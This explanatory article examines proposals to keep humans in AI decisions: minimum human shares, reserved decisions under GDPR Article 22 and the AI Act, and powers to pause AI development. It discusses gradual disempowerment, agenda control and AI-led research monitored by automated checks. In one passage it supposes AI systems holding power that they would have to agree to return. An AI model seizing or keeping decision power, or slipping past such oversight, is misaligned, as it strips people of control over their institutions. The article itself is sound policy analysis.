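# Keeping humans in the decision loop: minimum human shares of decisions, and powers to pause or slow AI

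## What is proposed, and the worry behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that people used to make alone, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to and how to word a law. Two kinds of proposals respond to this. One would guarantee people a role in decisions through a minimum share, a list of matters that only a person may settle, or AI systems that stop and wait for consent. The other would keep it possible to stop or slow the development of AI through company commitments, government powers, limits on chips or agreements between rivals. Both reflect the worry that authority in companies, governments and society could pass from people to AI systems (known as handover) without anyone having chosen it.

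Suppose a lender receives 480 loan applications a day and uses an AI system to judge them. In the first family of proposals, a rule might require the lender's own loan officers to decide at least 48 of them (a share floor). A statute might allow only a person to refuse an applicant (a reserved decision), or the software might halt at every loan above a set sum until an officer consents (an approval gate). None of these measures restricts the company that trained the model inside the software, which can release a stronger one next month.

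The second family of proposals starts with that company, which might pause the training of its next model, either by choice or on a government's order. The lender would notice no change that day, because the current model would still judge all 480 applications and no loan officer would get any work back. The first family governs how AI is used and the second how it is made, so success in one can leave the other's problem untouched. They do help each other a little. A slower supply of new models gives lenders and regulators longer to learn how the present one behaves, and a lender that still employs people who can judge a loan can more easily switch its system off.

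### Deciding, approving, vetoing, switching off

Much of the vocabulary comes from an expert group the European Commission appointed to advise it on AI. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines distinguish three arrangements. A human is *in the loop* if an AI system's action takes effect only after a person approves it. (The guidelines' own wording is looser; as the web guide *Human Agency and Oversight* restates it, a person must be able to intervene in every decision.) A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is *in command* if people keep final authority over the whole system, including what it is for and whether to use it.

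*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches these arrangements to levels of risk, with examples from loan approval and medicine. In its example of a human in the loop, an AI system picks candidates for a clinical trial and a researcher confirms each choice. In the on-the-loop example, another system processes reports of minor side effects and passes on only the ones it cannot handle. In the "in command" example, a researcher approves, changes or rejects the system's safety predictions, which is hard to tell apart from the first example. The labels often overlap like this, so it is safer to ask what the person has the power to do and what happens if that person does nothing.

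| Power | At the lender | If the person does nothing | What the power depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | An officer reads the file and reaches a judgement, with or without advice from the AI system | No loan | Knowledge of lending, and time for each file |
| Approving | The system recommends; an officer accepts or rejects | No loan | Enough understanding to spot a bad recommendation |
| Vetoing | The system's decision stands unless an officer objects in time | The decision takes effect | Noticing the bad case before the deadline |
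| Switching off | A manager takes the whole system out of service | The system carries on | A reason to act, and something to put in the system's place |

The difference between requiring an officer's approval and allowing a veto matters when the officer is too overworked to respond, because the loan is blocked under the first rule and goes through under the second. Switching the system off stops all its future decisions, good and bad, but does nothing for an applicant it wrongly refused last week.

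Using a power to pause an AI also requires information. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they send back no signals about the body's position. An operator may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it until too late.

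Even a person who decides every case may have less power than it seems. In an essay for *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center's 2023 collection of expert forecasts, the futurist Jamais Cascio thought the most common situation by 2035 would be people wrongly believing they were in control. They would choose freely, but only from options a system had presented. An option might be missing because the system rated it as obviously wrong, because it was hard to express in code, or because the system had never gathered the information that would suggest it. The power to determine which options people see is called agenda control. At the lender, an officer might pick one of three offers for each applicant and never see a fourth, such as a smaller loan with a guarantor. Cascio considered the loss minor as long as people can choose something the system didn't offer and know that they can.

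It is also hard to say what keeping humans "in command" requires. One of the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, is that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Conn (2017) asked several experts about it in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* The psychologist Joshua Greene wondered what would count as a violation, since people build the systems and in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He read the principle as allowing machines to make decisions, provided that people have deliberately chosen which ones. He expected this to get harder as systems become more flexible. An employer who tells a subordinate to solve a problem relies on many unspoken limits, and it is not obvious how to give a machine an open-ended task without handing over everything.

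### How control could pass to AI without a revolt

The worry behind most of the first family of proposals, and some of the second, is that people could lose control of AI without the revolt against its makers that stories usually feature. The lender described earlier, for example, could handle its 480 files a day with ten loan officers who each spend ten minutes on a file.

1. The lender buys an AI system that scores applications. The officers still decide, and they make fewer bad loans.
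2. A competitor starts to answer applicants within minutes. To keep up, the lender has its officers approve or reject the system's recommendations instead of working through each file.
3. That is quicker work, so eight officers leave and the lender does not replace them. The remaining two have two minutes a file. Few young people now train to judge credit, since they can see where the job is going.
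4. The two officers reject almost nothing. Management concludes that approval adds only delay, and gives them a veto over unusual cases instead.
5. The lender rebuilds its pricing, funding and customer service around instant answers.

Suppose the lender then wants people to make its decisions again. It has to find people with a skill that the trade no longer teaches, and operate more slowly than its rivals while they learn. Each step seemed reasonable to the manager who took it, and the AI system never resisted anyone.

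*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this pattern to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions need people in order to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a world where they don't. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and payment for labour around 60%. A government needs taxpayers, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order.

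If AI systems can do the work, people are needed less, and there is less pressure to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that drew most of its income from taxes on AI companies and policed its population with automated systems would depend on its citizens even less. Elections could continue, and politicians might still formally make the decisions while relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

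Several pressures push in this direction at once:

- Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not.
- A company can copy an AI system at the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers of people bear payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for software.
- Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which then makes the takeover more likely. This is what happened to the lender's trainees.

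Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one, and they use redistribution as an example. If people lose their wages and the state supports them out of AI profits, the economic problem eases. But citizens who once funded the state would then depend on its continued willingness to support them, when it has less reason to do so. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little control over what happens, from a severe one, in which people can no longer secure land, energy or food because richer automated buyers outbid them.

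The paper argues from incentives and historical comparisons, and leaves measuring how much of this has begun to later work. One measure it suggests is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) drew on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, with current and former British officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. He found that text from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, had entered an act of parliament without the public knowing. His sources described a quiet handover of control in the advice and intelligence that inform government decisions. This is good evidence that AI now does some of the drafting and advising. It is much weaker evidence that humans have lost control, since Parliament still had to pass the act and nothing in the account shows that officials could not go back to writing such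 text themselves.

The last step, the difficulty of taking a decision back, came up in a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that could oblige military contractors to keep Anthropic's models out of their defence work. The essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* says contractors can still separate AI from the rest of their business. It predicts that they will lose this ability once AI is involved in building and maintaining every product, and that most technology companies would then give up the government contract rather than the AI. This is conjecture about a dependence that does not yet exist, but it shows why "we can always switch it off" may no longer be true ten years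 after someone says it.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios of this sort portray people as too passive and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them move towards disaster without organising, striking or changing their minds, which is not how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He adds that people act on what they expect, much as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a sound bank, so the mere prospect of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI arrives.

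Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and coordinate. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion, the means by which people would resist. The two sides disagree about whether opposition would form fast enough, and in enough countries, to outweigh the gains from delegating. Jedlička identifies ways it could form but does not estimate their strength, and he calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic.

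Minimum human shares of decisions, decisions reserved for humans, and pauses on AI are all examples of the resistance he finds missing. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind one that drops them.

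### Why the speed of development came into it

The lender's slide could take twenty years, which gives a legislature time to notice and respond. The prospect of *recursive self-improvement* makes people doubt that there will be that much time. The term means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. While human researchers do the work, their number and working hours limit its pace. If AI systems take it over, each generation could take less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, so the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. A supervisory board that meets every quarter would meet four times during the first generation and once during the third, and it could miss the fourth and fifth entirely between two meetings.

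Such a halving may not happen, because experiments take time, chips are scarce, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Jedlička criticises a formal model of the process by Ishizaki and Sugiyama for assuming that limited resources are the only outside interference. The possibility still matters, because people with a guaranteed share of decisions must understand the systems they oversee. If those systems change faster than people can study them, people may keep their share formally but have no real control. This is the main reason some people who care about human control want a say over the pace of AI development as well as its use.

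### From 1960 to 2026

Wiener first set out his argument about speed in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. He was disputing a belief of the time, that a machine contains only what people put into it and therefore always remains open to human correction. He cited a program for playing checkers (draughts) that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. He granted that people might eventually come to understand any machine, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines must grow in step with their performance, and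 that people who start a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

Public demands to control the pace of AI development came much later. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. According to Links' *The silent bomb*, an essay in a socialist journal, on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down, and about 1,400 engineers at AI companies signed a petition for tools and international mechanisms to regulate the pace. In November 2026 a dispute followed over handing decisions to machines. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in *Time* on 1 December, Marshall (2026) wrote that the world was nearing a point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

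## Setting a minimum human share of decisions

The most direct answer to a gradual handover would be a share floor, a minimum percentage of decisions that people must make. No country appears to have enacted a general percentage, and no published proposal appears to name one. The closest proposal comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They give no figure, and they want each threshold to reflect what its area needs for decisions to be legitimate and reversible, which would mean different floors for different areas. The 10% in the examples below is only a round number.

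### What the rule has to specify

A 10% minimum means little until someone defines what counts as one decision. For the lender with 480 applications a day, the obvious unit is the application, but its AI system may also choose which documents to request, what interest rate to offer and when to chase a late payment, and a regulator could count any of these. A firm can also raise its human share by counting a group of AI decisions as one. If a large bank's officers decide 100 applications and its AI system decides 9,900, the human share is 1%. If the bank logs the system's work as 99 batches of 100, without treating any applicant differently, the human share becomes 100 out of 199, or just over 50%.

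The rule also needs a way to weight decisions. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 9,900 are worth $100 each and 100 are worth $1 million each, about $101 million in total.

| What people decide | Human share by number | Human share by value |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 smallest | 10% | about 0.1% |
| The 100 largest | 1% | about 99% |
| 11 of the largest | 0.11% | about 11% |
| 1,000 drawn at random | 10% | about 10% on average |

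The bank can meet a 10% floor by number by giving its staff a thousand trivial decisions and leaving almost all the money to the AI system. Eleven large decisions are enough to meet a 10% floor by value, which leaves the AI system to decide for nearly every ordinary customer. The size of a loan is also a poor measure of its importance, since a refused $100 loan may matter more to a family than a refused $1 million loan does to a property company. A regulator could weight decisions by how hard they are to undo, but that difficulty is much harder to measure than dollars.

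A random draw avoids some of this. If a lottery picks the 1,000 cases that go to people, the bank cannot choose the easy ones, and its officers get about ten of the large decisions a day (usually between four and sixteen). The bank can also compare how its officers and its AI system decide similar cases. But the officers spend most of their time on small, routine files.

The human share also depends on who counts as the decider. Suppose the AI system recommends an answer on all 480 applications and two officers sign each one. The human share is 100% if the decider is whoever signs, but zero if the decider must reach a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Financial regulators have taken a third approach. As National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains, they have long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. This establishes who is responsible, but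 a supervisor may be responsible for a million decisions without having looked at any of them. A minimum human share that counted supervised decisions as human would therefore place no limit on the AI system.

The accounting period determines how evenly human decisions must be spread over the year. The lender handles 120,000 applications in a year of 250 working days, so an annual 10% floor requires 12,000 human decisions. Its original ten officers could make them all in 25 days and leave the AI system to decide alone for the other 225. A daily floor prevents this, but the AI system must then stop on any day when every officer is ill. Measuring the share over a rolling month might be a tolerable compromise.

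Finally, an auditor has to check the firm's figures, because the firm has an obvious reason to overstate the human share. The auditor would need a log of who made each decision, when they made it, and what advice was on their screen. Many organisations may have no such log. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* covers a survey in which 70% of organisations delegated decisions to AI that a person would have made a year earlier, while only 49% could see and audit what their AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) did. The survey is weak evidence because it comes from Illumio, which sells security software and benefits from alarming results, but the gap it describes is plausible.

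### Why a floor is also a brake

Suppose people make *H* decisions and AI systems make *A*. A floor *s* requires that

*H* / (*H* + *A*) ≥ *s*

which rearranges to

*A* ≤ *H*(1 − *s*) / *s*.

With a floor of 10%, AI systems may make at most nine decisions for every human one. At 1% the limit is 99, at 25% it is three, and at 50% it is one. If people make *H* decisions and the minimum human share is *s*, the total number of decisions cannot exceed *H*/*s*. A firm that has reached this limit can increase that total only by having people make more decisions.

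At the lender, each officer can decide 48 files a day. With a 10% floor, ten officers would allow the lender to make 4,800 decisions a day in total, ten times the present volume. The lender has only 480 applications a day, so the floor would require just one officer. It would not have stopped eight of the ten officers from leaving in the slide towards automation described earlier. It would have constrained the lender only later, if the business grew. A floor meant to protect jobs or skills from the start has to be much higher than one meant to limit runaway volume.

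The floor also limits how much money automation can save. If a human decision costs, say, $20 and an automated one costs $0.02, the average cost with a 10% floor is about $2.02. That is about a tenth of what an all-human lender spends per decision and a hundred times what a fully automated one spends. Making the AI system cheaper would barely lower the average, because nearly all of it is the officers' pay. A competitor outside the rule therefore has a large cost advantage, which creates pressure discussed in a later section.

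The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where some people want to slow progress for its own sake. Human researchers working alone might take twelve months to make all the decisions that go into a new model. If they must still make 10% of them, with the same staff and the same number of decisions per model, no later model can take less than 1.2 months. If each generation otherwise took half as long as the one before, the fifth would be the first to reach this limit, because it would have taken only 0.75 months. These assumptions favor the limit, however. A team that delegates larger questions to its AI systems needs fewer decisions per model, which lowers the minimum time.

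If *H* is zero, *A* must be zero too, so a strike by all the officers would also stop the AI system. A share floor would restore by law a little of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove, which may appeal to defenders of floors more than to employers. That dependence would disappear again if the law let firms suspend the floor during strikes or emergencies.

### Counting power instead of decisions

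A person can take part in a decision without influencing it. Moon and Boudreaux try to capture this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A *minimal* coalition is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any member leaves.

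In a credit committee of five officers that decides by majority, any three officers form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and changes to the committee can illustrate each one.

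| Committee, deciding by majority | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officers | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three officers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three officers and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two officers and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five officers, choosing from options an AI system selected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

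The drop from five officers to three is *human disenfranchisement*, because fewer people take part in the decision. The two mixed committees show *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. In the committee with two officers and three AI systems, people hold 40% of the votes, well above a 10% floor. But if the three AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, the officers lose every time they disagree with it, so their 40% share gives them no power.

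The last row shows the third pathway, agenda control, and its figures are the same as those in the first row. Suppose a company has 200 applicants for a job. An AI system reduces them to three, and a committee of five people interviews those three and chooses one. By any simple count the human share is 100%, because people made the only appointment. But the AI system ruled out 197 of the 200 possible outcomes. If it favours one applicant, it can put her beside two plainly weaker ones, and the committee will freely choose her. The applicant the committee would have thought best may be among the 197, and the committee would not know. Boudreaux makes this point in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calling agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways and practically invisible.

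A standard result in social choice theory shows that an agenda-setter can control the outcome without hiding anything, just by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose one officer prefers plan A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the committee first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, plan C wins. If it starts with B against C, plan A wins, and if it starts with C against A, plan B wins.

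To deal with agenda control, a rule has to apply to the earlier stage, for example by letting people draw up the shortlist or by adding some randomly chosen rejected applicants to it. Boudreaux takes a similar precaution himself by writing down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be a military junta or, on the ordinary definition, a committee that acts only by unanimous vote, since its one minimal coalition is the whole committee. Who belongs to the coalition therefore matters. Boudreaux has in mind a coalition of AI systems, and he gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the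 skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

The model helps identify what to measure, but not how far the erosion has gone. To apply it to a real ministry, an analyst would have to decide whether an AI system whose advice everyone follows is a member of the coalition, and reasonable analysts could disagree. Boudreaux would track warning signs that are easier to measure: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the AI system handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend in each than its level on a given day.

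At the lender, for instance, officers might override 12% of recommendations in one year and 1% three years later. That could mean the officers have stopped checking the recommendations or the AI system has improved. If time per file has also fallen from ten minutes to two, and the system has moved from scoring applications to setting prices, it is more likely that the officers have stopped checking. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also propose that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to make the decisions. A minimum human share could help, since officers who decide a tenth of the files stay in practice.

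### AI's share of AI research

Some of the most detailed figures on AI's share of work concern the building of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale of automation levels (AL) from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI has no part in the work at AL0. At AL3 ("collaborates") it does large pieces under close human direction, and at AL4 ("leads") it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, working out what to do about it, building and testing a solution, and putting it into use without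 a person.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. This would satisfy a 10% floor on human decisions if people count as the deciders whenever Claude does not lead, which makes the human share 74%. If close collaboration also counts as AI's work, the human share is below 10% and Anthropic already falls short.

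The human share changes again when smaller units are counted. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and that an automatic monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked about 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, or one in 47,000. A second automatic system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, which implies a weekly total of roughly 50 to 100 million. People therefore saw about one in every one to two million transcripts by this route, though Anthropic's staff also direct the work in other ways. A percentage floor on individual agent actions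 would be impractical at this volume, so a workable rule would have to count projects or major choices.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It isn't obvious whether the resulting figures would be too high or too low. A model might mistake another model's confident summary for real leadership of a task, or miss human conversations that never reached Slack. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, provided the method stayed the same throughout.

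Outside checks have run into a different problem, which is confidentiality. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. An auditor checking a minimum human share of decisions would face the same conflict, because a detailed record of how a company divides its research between people and machines would also help its competitors.

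The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. The speed of progress is different from the share of work that AI leads. AI could lead most of the work while a shortage of chips held progress back, or it could lead a small part and still speed up progress because that part was the bottleneck. People who worry about recursive self-improvement care mainly about speed, so for them a minimum human share is an indirect tool.

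Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to receive figures of this kind. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI handoff" as the process by which people hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. A later Apollo report warns of the risks of handoff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models). According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the report calls on the government to get a much better view of the situation quickly, through reports on how much of the relevant loops companies have automated. Reporting is a more modest demand than a minimum human share, but no minimum could work without it.

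Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also calls for more public visibility into automated AI research. It says that if it ever becomes necessary to slow AI down, the government should specify thresholds at which such research is likely to pose severe risks, then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. If a threshold were set as a share of research led by AI, it would imply a minimum share led by humans. The researchers are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm.

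### Two pilots and two railway workers

Some industries already have rules that set a minimum number of people per vehicle, rather than a percentage. US regulations require at least two pilots on airline flights. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Such rules limit the volume of activity much as a minimum human share does. An airline with 600 pilots on duty can have at most 300 aircraft in the air, however good its autopilots are.

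The main cost is the second person's pay and training, and work is delayed when that person falls ill. The expense matters a lot to railroads because they compete with trucks that carry one driver. Their trade association objected that nobody had shown the 2024 rule would improve safety. When the regulator first proposed such a rule in 2016, it conceded that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe.

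Supporters of minimum crew sizes point to rare emergencies. In 2013 a lone engineer parked an oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic without setting enough hand brakes. It rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Supporters of two-person crews say that a colleague might have caught the mistake, and opponents reply that better brake rules would also have prevented it. In a cockpit, the second pilot checks the first and can take over if the first collapses. Airlines fly so safely with two pilots that regulators expect anyone who wants fewer to prove that it would be just as safe. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, but in 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current two-pilot operations. A minimum crew size can therefore last for decades without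 proof that it helps, provided that the people who want to reduce it have to prove that a smaller crew would be as safe.

A required minimum number of people can still shrink. Some long-distance airliners of the 1950s had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced the last two, and in 1981 a US presidential task force accepted that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without a flight engineer. If the rule was meant to keep flying safe, these reductions look like a success, since each had to survive scrutiny and flying kept getting safer. But the rule failed to guarantee human involvement, because the number fell whenever machines could do the work. The railway rule has been less stable. The regulator withdrew its 2016 proposal in 2019, a court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the 2024 rule then let railroads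 apply for exceptions.

Aviation also offers an example of a token presence. In 2015 a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. Europe's aviation safety agency then recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. Airlines complied by sending in a cabin crew member, who could open the door but not fly the aircraft, whenever a pilot left. The agency relaxed its advice in 2016, and German airlines dropped the practice the next year.

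Rules that set a minimum train crew are comparatively easy to audit, because an inspector can board a train and count the crew. It is harder to tell from a loan file whether a person made the decision or copied a machine's recommendation.

### Ways around a floor

Firms could get around a minimum human share by having people make more trivial decisions. If the minimum is 10%, every extra human decision permits nine more automated ones, so a bank might have its staff decide thousands of stationery orders and count them alongside its loan decisions. To prevent this, the law can apply the minimum separately to each kind of decision, define a decision as one outcome for one applicant, and require firms to choose the human cases by lottery. Each of these measures makes cheating harder but also makes the rule longer, and a regulator would probably have to revise the definitions every time firms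 reorganised their work.

Token decisions are harder to prevent. An employee who clicks "approve" every ten seconds makes 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour day, which under a 10% floor permits 25,920 automated ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight and that long use of AI systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. Defenders of a floor can reply that an officer who has to work through a file without seeing a recommendation gets the practice that an officer who reviews recommendations loses. That reply holds only if the law counts unaided decisions alone, which makes the rule more expensive. Even then, an officer could paste the file into a chatbot on a personal phone without leaving anything unusual in the log.

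The remaining way to avoid a floor is to move decisions to a country without one, as a lender could do through a foreign subsidiary. For services to the public, a government can address this fairly well by basing the rule on where the affected person lives, so that anyone who lends to a resident must meet the floor wherever the computers are. AI research has no applicant whose residence could determine which country's rule applies. A company could automate its research abroad and sell the finished model at home, and buyers couldn't tell from the model how many of the decisions behind it people had made. A government could require records as a condition of sale, but it would have to trust an auditor in a country whose own government might want to keep the research there.

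## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Laws that reserve decisions for people mostly cover whole kinds of decision, such as dismissals or prison sentences, rather than a percentage of decisions. This removes most of the problems of counting decisions, because the law covers every decision of that kind, whatever its value.

The human workload then depends on how many of the reserved decisions arise. Under the statute in the earlier example, the lender's AI system may grant loans but only a person may refuse one. If 30% of the 480 daily applications are refused, the lender needs three officers to handle the 144 files. If a recession doubled the refusal rate to 60%, it would need six. At the costs assumed earlier, a refusal would cost the lender $20 and an approval $0.02, so the rule also gives the lender an incentive to approve loans. A legislature may welcome that incentive in health insurance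 but regret it in banking.

A law that reserves decisions for people has to define what counts as a decision and what a person must do to count as having made it. Most gaps in existing laws come from one of these two definitions.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this right as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

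The ban has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that qualified for the contract exception could therefore refuse all 144 applicants automatically. If one in ten of them asked for human intervention, its officers would look at about 14 files a day, each after the refusal had taken effect.

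Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot take a decision outside the article, which covers "solely" automated decisions, by adding a token human signature. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

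A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted her data, calling the method a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

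The Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. On the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

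Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies could get around the article by splitting the work. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency as well as the lender. The judgment is a rare legal answer to agenda control because it covers the earlier stage at which a machine has in effect settled the matter, even if a bank officer signs off at the end.

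It is unclear how far the reasoning extends. The commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was doubtful whether a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. "Almost all cases" clearly covers a bank that follows the score 98% of the time, but it gives little guidance for one that follows it 70% of the time. The agency also has to know how its customers use the score, which it does not control. And the ruling addressed a three-party arrangement, so a firm that runs its own scoring software could argue that the judgment does not cover it.

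Article 22 has not yet been amended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that necessity would then depend on how a company designs its service, so a company could justify automated decisions by building its business model on them. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group, whose *Assessment of the first draft* (EDRi, 2026) found that the member states had removed the change from an early compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mentions no change to Article 22. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which must first agree its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data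 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

The EU has gone further for platform workers, such as delivery riders who get their jobs through an app. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

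Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that firms use to hire or dismiss workers or to judge creditworthiness. It requires the companies that build these systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

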